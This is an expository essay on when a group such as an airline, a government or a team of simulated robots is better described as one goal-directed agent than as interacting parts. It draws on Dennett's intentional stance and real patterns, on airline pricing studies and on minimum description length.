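# One agent or many parts: comparing predictive descriptions of a group

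## What is compared when a group is described as one agent

People often talk about a group as if it were a single agent with beliefs and a goal. They say that a company wants a market, a family decided to move, or a government fears its neighbour. Someone who knew the group's parts well enough could instead describe those parts and how they affect one another. Philosophers, economists, political scientists and AI researchers have disagreed about which kind of description is right. Much of that disagreement becomes empirical once both sides have to make predictions. We can then check which description predicts the group's behaviour better, which is shorter, and which still holds after something in the group has changed.

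For example, a business journalist might write that an airline "wants" a route between two cities. Here is that description, spelled out, beside two others.

| Kind of description | What it contains | The airline |
|---|---|---|
| One-agent description | A single chooser with beliefs and a goal | The airline knows roughly how many people want to fly and picks the fares that will earn it the most |
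| Component-level description | A model of each part and of how the parts affect one another | One department schedules flights, another draws up a list of fares, a third forecasts demand, and a computer program turns their work into a price |
| Aggregate description | Statistics or simple laws for the whole, with no goal | The airline's sales grow or shrink by a random percentage each year, and the percentage varies less for large companies than for small ones |

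Economists have learned more from the aggregate description than its lack of detail would suggest. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) takes up a tradition in which a firm's size changes by a random factor each year, and the spread of growth rates shrinks with size, roughly as size to the power −0.2. A firm a hundred times larger than another therefore has growth rates about 40 per cent as spread out. If large firms were bundles of small independent businesses, the exponent would be −0.5 and the figure 10 per cent. The law doesn't include wants, and no one could use it to forecast next Tuesday's fare, so it can be compared with the other two descriptions only on questions about growth.

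The evidence on fares is unusually good. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) studies a large US airline using two years of data on 300,000 flights and the code of the airline's pricing program. The network planning department chooses routes and plane sizes. The pricing department writes a menu of fares for each flight, say $100, $150 and $200. Revenue management forecasts demand at each fare. The program then decides how many of the remaining seats to release at each fare, and the customer sees the lowest fare that still has seats. The program treats each flight in isolation, ignoring that customers may choose between a morning flight and an evening one.

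To test the one-agent description, Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated the prices a single revenue-maximising agent would have charged on routes with at most two flights a day. That agent would have earned 13 per cent more than the real airline while selling 14 per cent fewer seats, and its prices would have been quite different. The result counts against one strict version of the one-agent description, in which the agent never errs and cares only about revenue. The airline's internal presentations also list the share of seats filled as a measure of performance, so a single agent that also valued filling seats might come closer to the real prices.

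### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires by how well they predict behavior. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. A player taking the physical stance would trace the electrical energy through the machine until a move came out, which would work in principle but which nobody could do. A player taking the design stance reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. A player taking the intentional stance ignores the program, works out the best move given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it.

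Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction less work, but each move adds an assumption that can fail. A prediction from the design stance depends on the design being intact, so it will fail for an alarm clock full of liquid helium. A prediction from the intentional stance also depends on the design being good, so it will fail where a chess program has a weakness. In 1971 Dennett regarded the choice among the three stances as practical. The program's opponent takes the intentional stance, the programmer takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

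Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in volume really is a believer. He raised the objection that a lectern could then count as a rational agent, since we can correctly predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He answered that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

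The lectern is an example of a general result. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that, within their mathematical framework, every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. For example, if a goal is achieved whatever the system does, every action is optimal. Usually many such descriptions fit the same behaviour, so we learn very little from finding a goal that fits a group's behaviour until we compare that fit with a rival description's.

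The stances do not correspond one-to-one with the three kinds of description in the table. For example, a component-level description of the airline can take the design stance towards the pricing program and the intentional stance towards each department.

### What a one-agent description has to state

The statement "The airline wants the route" is too vague to be wrong. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Allison (1968) set out what analysts assume when they treat a government as a single chooser. They assume that the government has one set of goals, one list of options as it perceives them, and one estimate of what would follow from each, and that it picks the option whose consequences rank highest. The set of goals is equivalent to a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

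Allison also wrote that, in practice, analysts using this model start from what the nation did and infer that it must have had a goal for which the act was the best means. This inference always finds a goal, much as one can always find a goal for the lectern. To use the model for prediction, an analyst has to specify the goal before predicting the act.

Real decision-makers also make mistakes, and a description that allows for none is refuted by the first one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) allows for mistakes with an error rate, ε. Its agent has a model of its environment and a utility function, and takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε. If *k* of its *n* options are best, each of those has probability (1 − ε)/*k* and each of the others has probability ε/(*n* − *k*). Suppose an airline picks one of four fares each morning, exactly one fare is best for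 its goal, and ε is 0.1. The best fare then has probability 0.9 and the other three about 0.033 each. As ε rises towards 0.75, the goal affects the forecast less. At 0.75 all four fares have probability 0.25, so the goal no longer affects the forecast.

Orseau and colleagues contrast such agents with what they call devices, systems that an observer describes directly by how inputs produce outputs, without referring to a goal. The airline's pricing program is a device when an observer describes it as code.

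### One agent against several

The alternative to describing a group as one agent is often to describe it as several agents, rather than as a set of mechanisms. Allison illustrated this with a chess game that an observer follows on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The observer will naturally assume that one player is choosing each side's moves and trying to win. After several games, the moves might be better explained by a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces according to a fixed routine, or by several players with separate aims who bargain over the moves. For example, a black rook might make a move that contributes to the loss of a black knight and gains Black nothing, except that the rook becomes the chief guardian of its corner of the board. The move would be a blunder if one player were trying to win, but it makes sense if the rook belongs to a faction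 with its own aims.

Similarly, the airline's revenue management department made forecasts that were too high for 93 per cent of flights, but when Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated lowering the forecasts alone, revenue fell by between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent. The pricing department kept offering fares that were too low according to the forecasters' own model of demand, but removing those fares in a simulation reduced revenue by 0.9 per cent. Given the program and what the other department was doing, neither department could help the company by correcting its apparent mistake in the ways the simulations tried. The successful alternative to describing the airline as one agent therefore described two fairly sensible agents, a crude program and a flight schedule that the economists took as fixed.

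Comparing a one-agent description with a weak description of the parts makes the one-agent description look better than it is. If the economists had compared their single revenue-maximiser with a model in which departments set fares at random, the single-agent model might well have predicted fares better, but this would have shown only that fares are not random.

The same problem exists in any comparison of models, because a richer model can improve forecasts and still do worse than a simpler one. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) fitted small statistical models to groups of AI agents that repeatedly exchange opinions. For agents running on Qwen, a language model, including past opinions improved the forecasts once the model had three observed rounds to work from. But a simple two-state model fitted to those three rounds predicted better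 than the model that tracked each agent's neighbours, even after an adjustment to the neighbour model's baseline.

### Prediction, brevity and intervention

The most direct test is to predict behaviour that the forecaster has not seen. Most forecasts are probabilities, so the test needs a way to score them. A common score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, so a forecaster who gave the actual fare a probability of 0.5 scores 1 bit, and one who gave it 0.25 scores 2 bits.

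Over ten days, the airline with four fares might charge the best fare nine times and another fare once. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every fare a probability of 0.25 has a total log loss of 20 bits. A forecaster who uses the one-agent description with ε at 0.1 loses about 0.15 bits on each of the nine days and 4.9 on the other, roughly 6.3 in all. With ε at zero, the other fare has probability zero, so the loss is infinite. Log loss is very high for confident predictions that turn out wrong, and on average a forecaster does best by stating the true probabilities.

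A description must be tested on days that were not used to build it. A list of the past month's fares "predicts" that month with no loss but is useless for predicting the next. One-agent descriptions can have the same problem, because an analyst who has already seen the fares can pick a utility function that suits them. Itkin guarded against this in the usual way, by dividing the 60 questions that the AI agents discussed into 30 for fitting the models, 12 for choosing among their settings and 18 only for scoring them. Itkin kept all the data from each question in the same set, so no model was tested on a question used to train it.

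The verdict on a model also depends on whether it is scored on the group or on its members, because it can predict the group well while getting the members wrong. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a model to communities of AI agents and compares its output with communities not used in the fitting. The model came within about ten percentage points on the shares of different group outcomes, such as a lasting split or a lasting majority. It overestimated how many individual agents kept flipping back and forth, but these errors largely cancelled out in the group figures.

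Descriptions can also be compared by brevity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down the description together with whatever it fails to predict. This is the idea behind the principle of minimum description length. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, while "It wants to win at Go" is six words. But predicting a move from those six words requires being good at Go, so the shortest description can also be among the hardest to use.

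An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. A description that has predicted well for years may fail after an intervention because it leaves out the part that was changed. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives the example of a gas controlled by Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that sorts molecules one by one. An observer who sees only the gas will conclude that it wants to shrink, and this prediction will hold only while the demon keeps sorting.

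Social scientists have tended to treat prediction and causal explanation as separate tasks. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, complain that their field has looked for causal mechanisms while often ignoring whether the resulting accounts predict anything. The airline example shows why researchers need both. If an economist estimates demand by assuming that the observed fares are optimal for a single chooser, travellers appear more sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated benefit they get from flying is a quarter of what it should be. Any forecast of how a new policy would affect them then has the same error. Hortaçsu and colleagues also note that standard models of competition, which treat each firm as one chooser, have failed to predict prices after mergers. They only simulated their own interventions, using the company's real code but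 estimated customers, and the airline never tried them.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formalizes the intervention test using causal abstraction, which requires a simpler model to produce the same results as a detailed one under a stated set of interventions. The paper applies the test to simulated countries.

### What the observer can afford

A perfect component-level description of a group may be useless because nobody has the data or the time to run it. That is the usual argument for describing the group as one agent, and it is a good one, but sometimes the one-agent description is harder to compute. On airline routes with more than two flights a day, treating the airline as a single chooser would require working out the best fare for, on average, 40 billion states, or combinations of circumstances. Hortaçsu and colleagues could not solve that problem and left those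 routes out. The departments' program needed little enough computation for the company to run it every day. Dennett noticed the same difficulty with chess computers in 1971. A player who is worse than the machine at finding the best move cannot reliably predict the machine's move by looking for the best one.

Dennett used an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick to consider whether being an agent depends on how clever the observer is. In the example, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict what happens on Wall Street particle by particle. Dennett imagined one of them in a forecasting contest with a human. Both observe Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and tell someone dear to her to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home, since the boss is coming to dinner. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with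 a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after computing an immense number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevented a crash. Their predictions are equally accurate, but the human needed only one side of a telephone call to make it.

Dennett held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter. He imagined a Martian who uses physics to foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone dial when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian overlooks what Dennett called a real pattern if it does not see that countless other movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. It then cannot say which changes to the scene would matter.

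## Dennett's cellular automaton and the reality of patterns

Dennett said in 1981 that the Martian would overlook a real pattern, but he left open what makes a pattern real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that takes fewer bits than listing them item by item. He wanted to know whether people really have beliefs, but he started with a much less contentious example, black bars on a white page.

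### Bars hidden by noise

Dennett used a computer program to print six pictures, frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row starts with ten black dots, followed by ten white, ten black and so on, which gives five black bars. The program also added random noise, in amounts that he varied. In frames A and C, the noise makes about 25 per cent of the dots the wrong colour, but the bars are still visible. Frame D is nearly perfect. Frame F has so much noise that it looks entirely random, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

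Suppose someone wants to send a frame. A bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn, works for any picture, with or without a pattern, and takes 900 bits. The sender could instead describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for the exceptions, plus a few for the bars.

With 25 per cent noise, a plain list of the wrong dots would take about 2,250 bits (225 dots at ten bits each), far more than the bit map. But the sender could number all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and send only the number of the right one. That takes about 725 bits, so describing the bars still saves something. If half the dots are wrong, even this method needs about 900 bits, and the bits that describe the bars are wasted.

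Whether a pattern exists therefore depends on the best description there is, which may not be the first one people think of. Dennett held that a pattern exists if a more efficient description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the bars easily because human eyes are good at detecting edges. Most people would miss the pattern if the same dots were written as a string of letters and digits, but it would still be there.

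Dennett also explained why the sender can't claim the shortest description by agreeing with the friend to call the last picture "F". A general code needs a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and there are so many frames that some names would have to be 900 bits long.

### Gliders

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off.

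A glider is a group of five cells that this rule carries across the grid. Here it is over four steps, with # for a cell that is on:

```
Time 0     Time 1     Time 2     Time 3     Time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

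At time 0 the top cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it turns off. The cell at the left end of the second row has three, so it turns on. By time 4 the original shape is back, one cell down and one cell to the right. By time 8 it contains none of its five original cells. The shape has moved even though the rule doesn't include movement and each cell stays in place.

Predicting where the glider will be after 400 steps by updating every cell on a 200-by-200 grid means applying the rule 16 million times. An observer who knows that the glider moves one cell down and one cell right every four steps can divide 400 by four and conclude that it will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right.

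Unlike the rule for cells, which never fails, the forecast for a glider holds only if nothing gets in its way. Stray cells can break a glider, and another configuration, called an eater, can destroy one in four steps. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can build things with them, in principle even a working computer with a stream of gliders as its memory tape. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would take about 10 trillion cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across.

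Such a computer could play chess, though its screen would look like a haze of dots to someone who didn't know this. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could take the intentional stance, look for a good move, and predict which stream of gliders would come out next. This is vastly less work than following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

The case for the reality of patterns is usually less clear-cut than the Game of Life suggests. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, points out that its patterns let an observer recover every cell exactly, whereas most patterns in science lose information. The gas laws use three quantities to describe roughly 10²³ particles. These laws are only approximate, and Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume, holds only when the volume changes slowly. Ladyman also notes that the cells are the only evidence for a glider,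 while scientists can detect a real object or property, such as temperature, in several independent ways. Groups of people are more like gases in both respects. A description of what a company wants leaves out nearly everything its staff do, and the evidence for a goal is stronger when it shows up in both the company's prices and its hiring than when it shows up only in its prices.

### Mild realism about beliefs

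Dennett thought that beliefs are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are, a position he called mild realism. No one could find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but physicists use it to make good predictions. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but no one has any use for it. On his view, beliefs belong with centres of gravity because people predict one another so well by using them.

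Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences written in an inner language. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which scientists would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett replied to Churchland that a detailed description of the brain would predict more but might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

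To argue against Fodor, Dennett printed another set of bars, but this time no part of the program drew a bar. The program scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced columns. It then placed a window three dots high at random on the picture and changed all three dots to the majority colour. After many repetitions of this step, fairly sharp bars appeared. A careful observer can tell them from the first set because their edges are more often slightly out of place, but Dennett argued that it can still be sensible to describe both sets as bars. Similarly, a pattern in a group's behaviour that looks like the work of a single plan can come from many small local processes, none of which contains the plan.

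### What the Martian would miss

The Martian objection is that we may attribute beliefs only because we think too slowly to predict behavior from physics. A Martian who could predict the stockbroker's every movement from physics would seem not to need to attribute beliefs to the stockbroker, and perhaps there are none. Dennett replied that the stockbroker could have placed the same order with many other movements. Similarly, many different devices can screw into a spark plug's socket and make an engine run, and someone who doesn't know this hasn't understood the engine.

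The Martian could run its calculations again with another broker, or with an order by post, and see that the market hardly changed. To say what these cases have in common, it would have to group them as orders for 500 shares, and then it would have found the pattern. So the reply shows that there is a pattern to find, and that predicting one sequence of events in complete detail doesn't amount to finding it. It is less clear that Dennett established his stronger claim, that the pattern can be described only from the intentional stance, because a sufficiently patient Martian might have its own vocabulary for the same groupings.

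Dennett admitted that his story about the forecasting contest is odd, because the Martian, by competing against a human, already treats its opponent as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He took this to support his view, arguing that any creature that makes theories and shares them has to think of itself, and of those it learns from, as having beliefs.

### When two observers disagree

People notice different patterns in the same data, partly because they know different things. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. If patterns depend this much on the observer, they may seem to exist only in the observer's mind.

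Dennett answered with a story about two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects it to be wrong fairly often, and looks for odds that allow for this. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that it makes money. Jones's pattern also takes much less work to use, so he can place more bets and may end up richer than Brown.

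If Jones is wrong a quarter of the time, his forecasts have an average log loss of about 0.81 bits per dot, compared with about 0.29 for Brown's and 1 for random guessing. Both patterns are real because both forecasts do better than random guessing, and Brown's predicts better. Jones's forecasts take less effort, which log loss does not measure.

In Dennett's harder case, two people, Jones and Brown, interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do but sometimes bet differently, even on whether she will take her own life. Each wins some of these bets, and the record of wins and losses may not help either of them improve. Dennett concluded that in that case no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. He still counted it against an interpretation if its defender had to keep inventing excuses for it, for example that Ella mistook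 the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

In *True Believers*, Dennett had thought that ties of this kind hardly matter in practice for human beings, because people do so many different things that rival interpretations soon differ in how well they predict. Ties may matter more for groups. A committee that votes six times a year provides much less evidence than one person does in an afternoon, so two accounts of what it wants could predict its votes equally well for a long time.

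### Usefulness and existence

A useful description can be false. The philosopher Peter Smith made this point against Dennett. Astronomers can treat the Earth and the Moon as two points when they calculate the pull between them, though neither is a point. Dennett himself gave the example of economists who assume that everyone in a market is perfectly rational and has perfect information. They find the assumption too useful to give up, though it leads to many errors.

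Dennett replied that success needs an explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart correctly shows where the rocks are. Astrology also offers elaborate patterns and has plenty of followers, but Dennett remarked that people have got rich only by selling these patterns and never by betting on them. He added that one can test a predictive pattern by changing things. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean matters more than its colour or lettering.

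Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that physicists already reason like this. A small sealed box of water contains around 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description of them needs six times as many numbers. Physicists can also describe the water as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly, and they have derived the equations for the fluid from the motion of the atoms. The atoms are themselves patterns in something more basic, as are the electrons inside them, and even the best current theory of particles only approximates some unknown deeper theory. Anyone who calls the fluid a convenient way of talking, because only the bottom level exists, therefore has to deny the existence of everything described by the theories that scientists have confirmed.

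That is a good reason not to dismiss a company's goals merely because the company is made of people, but it does not show that any particular company has goals. Wallace notes that physicists want a new kind of object to be useful and to belong to a theory derived or constructed from the level below. Physicists can derive the fluid equations, but economists have no comparable derivation of what an airline wants from facts about its staff. Smith's objection also still has some force, since a description may succeed because of some of its assumptions and despite others. A model of a family as one careful planner might predict its savings well because the family does save steadily, even if no one in it plans.

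### Whether patterns come too cheaply

The test may be too easy to pass. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) observes that any set of data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers do this with sea height. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins, about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies, and about 20 centimetres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other because of factors such as tides, currents and wind. When oceanographers describe one of these patterns, they treat the finer ones as noise, and each pattern has real causes. McAllister argues that no available criterion separates real patterns from spurious ones, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

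The conclusion seems too strong. Subtracting the effect of the Earth's spin from the measurements shrinks their range from 20 kilometres to about 150 metres, which saves about seven bits per measurement. Subtracting a random squiggle saves nothing, and the squiggle itself takes bits to describe. Compression therefore rules out most of the infinitely many patterns. But it leaves many nearly identical ones, such as slightly different estimates of the bulge at the equator, and it would be odd to call them all real.

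James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that people can use it to calculate things about cases they haven't observed. It must also carry information about some data more efficiently than a bit map does, and no simpler real pattern may already account for all of that data. They measured simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program for producing something takes to run. They aimed to keep all and only the patterns that a complete description needs.

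In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez restated this definition using the length of the shortest program instead of its running time, and found a gap in it. They imagined a file made of two copies of the same 600 megabytes of random digits. The first third of those digits is a real pattern in the file, since it appears twice. Adding 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to that third makes it a worse pattern, but the definition still counts it as real, because it carries information about the file and nothing simpler reproduces the whole file.

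Their repair compares patterns directly. *K*(*P*) is the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern *P*, and *K*(*D*|*P*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data *D* given *P* as input. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that *K*(*D*|*P*,*Q*) = *K*(*D*|*P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*). That is, *P* is simpler than *Q*, and adding *Q* to *P* doesn't shorten the program that produces the data. This removes the noisy pattern, but it doesn't stop people from rigging the data, since anyone can make a random string "real" by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. Suñé and Martínez therefore require that the data come from actual research.

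### Brains that look for patterns

In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) connects Dennett's idea with predictive coding to suggest how people find patterns. Predictive coding compresses a signal by predicting it and recording only the errors, which is also how the sender of the noisy bars saved bits. Some neuroscientists think the brain perceives the world this way, constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its model when it is wrong. If so, everyday beliefs about tables, tigers and other people are patterns that brains have extracted from their input. Gładziejewski assumes that these theories describe what neurons do, while other researchers treat them only as useful mathematics.

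No computer program can calculate the length of the shortest possible description for every set of data, so brains and scientists have to choose among the descriptions they have thought of, which may not include the shortest. Gładziejewski illustrates the choice with the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the pattern and 10 for the errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, and copying out the string takes 16. The second description is the shortest of the three, at 10 bits. But the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, which by the same count takes only 8 bits.

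### Patterns in a group and in its parts

Philosophers have extended the argument to organisations and claimed that they also show real patterns of belief. If they do, that doesn't settle whether the same organisation has other real patterns. Dennett said explicitly that one pattern does not rule out another. We have even less reason to expect a conflict with a group than with Ella, because a one-agent description and a component-level description work at different scales, like descriptions of the fluid and the atoms.

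The rule Suñé and Martínez proposed gives the same result in most cases. A detailed model of each member of a family may contain all the information about the family's behaviour that a short description of its goal gives, but because the model is longer, it does not make the description dispensable. The detailed model isn't dispensable either if it contains more information, such as who did the shopping.

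A one-agent description is unnecessary when a simpler description of the parts makes all the same predictions. For example, someone might say that a line of cars on a motorway wants to stay together and believes that braking hard would break it up. "Each driver stays two seconds behind the car in front" is simpler, and it also predicts what will happen when one car slows down.

To be real, a pattern only has to describe the data more compactly than a bare list does and not be redundant, so two real patterns can differ greatly in how well they predict. A journalist who says that the airline wants a route may do better than chance at predicting whether it will still fly there next year. But the journalist would do badly at predicting its fares, and a description of the departments and their program would predict those much better.

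## Ten simulated robots and the length of each description

Dennett's criterion for a real pattern requires a description to be shorter than a bare list of the data, and several rival descriptions of one group can meet it. One can choose among them using minimum description length, a statistical method that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) starts from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them. The best model is the one that makes the whole record shortest.

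### The two parts of a description

The statistician Peter Grünwald gives the earliest and simplest version of the method as a sum. In the notation of Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the total length is

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the model *H*, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data *D* for someone who already has the model.

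The second part equals the model's total log loss on the data, so a model that is often wrong can still save bits, as with Dennett's noisy bars.

The first part keeps a model from winning only because it has enough adjustable numbers to fit past data. Each number must shorten the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state the number. Specifying one of *M* options takes log₂ *M* bits, so specifying one of eight possible goals takes 3 bits.

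A number estimated from the data, such as an error rate, could have infinitely many decimal places, so the sender has to round it. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, chose the rounding that makes the total description shortest. An estimate from *n* observations is typically uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so finer detail is wasted. That leaves roughly √*n* values worth telling apart, and specifying one of them takes log₂ √*n* bits, or half of log₂ *n*. With 1,000 observations, this is about 5 bits. If the true proportion of errors is 5 per cent and the sender writes 5.1 per cent, the description of the data becomes only about 0.015 bits longer.

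The half-log term is an approximation. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put the number of bits needed to describe a single error rate within a constant of it. For other models the constant can matter, because two models with equally many adjustable numbers can differ in how many patterns they fit. Grünwald describes an experiment with two laws, each with two adjustable numbers, that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as light, to how strong it seems. The experimenters generated small samples from one law and fitted both laws to them. The wrong law fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials.

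Rissanen regarded a model as a language for describing useful properties of the data, and he did not assume that any of the competing models was true. The method can therefore be used to compare how many bits each description of a group takes, without deciding whether the group really is one agent.

### Robots that err separately

This example is invented. Ten simulated robots each move left or right in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 1,000 moves. In every round, a target appears at random on the left or the right. Every description can use the target's side without listing it, because listing it would add the same 100 bits to each. Grünwald leaves inputs out of such comparisons for the same reason.

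An observer who ignores the target and treats every move as a coin toss needs 1,000 bits. The other descriptions give a robot one of four goals: reaching the target, avoiding it, going left or going right. Naming one of the four takes 2 bits.

In the first data set every robot heads for the target, but each move has a 5 per cent chance of going the wrong way, independently of all the others. At that rate, a correct move takes 0.074 bits to encode and a wrong one takes 4.32. If each robot errs exactly five times, the ten robots make 950 correct moves and 50 wrong ones, which together take about 286 bits.

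An observer who describes the robots one by one states ten goals, which take 20 bits, and ten error rates, which take 33 bits, or 3.3 for each rate estimated from 100 moves. The whole description takes about 340 bits. Another observer notices that the robots are alike and states one goal and one error rate for all of them. The goal takes 2 bits and the rate, estimated from 1,000 moves, takes 5. This whole description takes about 293 bits.

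A third observer describes the team as a single agent that wants all ten robots to reach the target, and says each robot carries out its orders with a 5 per cent chance of a slip. This description also takes about 293 bits, because it has the same goal and error rate as the second observer's and gives each possible sequence of moves the same probability. The robots' shared goal is therefore no reason to prefer describing them as one agent.

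In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) simulated three hunters who could each catch a hare alone, for 1 point, or join with at least one other to corner a stag and split 20 points. In one model, each hunter works out what an imaginary "team-agent" controlling the whole team would do, then plays its own part. This can be described as a single plan or as three individuals who reason alike. In the rival model, each hunter pursues its own points, taking the others' expected moves as given. The two models often predict different moves, so observing a few steps could show which one fits better. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be closing in on a stag, but then one turned aside for a hare, and both the computer and the human observers stopped classifying them as a team.

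The 37 people in the study judged who was cooperating with whom, and the computer's inferences mostly matched theirs. This is evidence about how people recognise teams, but Shum and colleagues did not test whether people recognise real teams correctly.

### Robots that err together

In the second data set the robots again make 50 wrong moves, but they make them together. The whole team goes the wrong way in five rounds and the right way in the other 95. Describing the robots as independent followers of one rule still takes 293 bits, because that description uses only the number of errors, not their timing. It also makes the data very unlikely, since ten independent robots with a 5 per cent error rate would all go wrong together only about once in ten trillion rounds.

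Now suppose that one agent picks a side for the whole team in each round. There are only 100 choices to describe, 95 right and 5 wrong, and they take about 29 bits. With 2 bits for the goal and 3.3 for the error rate, the total is about 34. This description saves 259 bits because once one robot's move in a round is known, the other nine take no extra bits.

A component-level description can save nearly as many bits. In it, one robot is the leader, which heads for the target with a 5 per cent error rate, and the other nine copy it. Naming the leader among ten robots takes 3.3 bits, and the rest of the description needs as many bits as before, for a total of about 37.

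| Description | First data set (separate errors) | Second data set (joint errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Every move is a coin toss | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Ten robots, each with its own goal and error rate | 340 | 340 |
| Ten independent robots sharing one rule | 293 | 293 |
| One agent whose ten robots slip independently | 293 | 293 |
| All ten move together, to an unpredictable side | ruled out | 100 |
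| One agent that picks a side for the whole team | ruled out | 34 |
| A leader and nine followers | ruled out | 37 |

The last three descriptions fail on the first data set because they assign zero probability to any round in which the robots split up, and with independent errors, about 40 rounds in 100 would contain a split. Allowing each robot to stray occasionally would add about 5 bits for the extra error rate. On the second data set, this would bring the one-agent total to about 39 bits and the leader total to about 42.

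The 100-bit row is an aggregate description that specifies only that the robots move as a block, without any goal. On the second data set, it is shorter than the description of ten independent robots that each have the goal of reaching the target. Most of the improvement over coin tossing therefore comes from the robots' moving together. Adding the goal shortens the aggregate description by another 66 bits.

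As with the airline, comparing the one-agent description only with a weak alternative would make it look even better. Describing the ten robots one by one takes 340 bits, over 305 more than describing them as one agent. About 46 of those bits are saved by stating one rule instead of ten, which any description of identical robots can do. The other 259 are saved because the robots' moves are correlated.

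### Removing the leader

The one-agent description is 3.3 bits shorter than the leader-and-followers description, which corresponds to a factor of ten in probability. It has this small advantage only because the observer must name one robot as the leader in the other description. All ten choices fit the moves equally well, because the robots always move together. The observer could instead average the predictions over the ten possible leaders. Grünwald shows that such an average never takes more bits than naming one possibility and using it to describe the moves. Here the average takes 34 bits, the same as the one-agent description.

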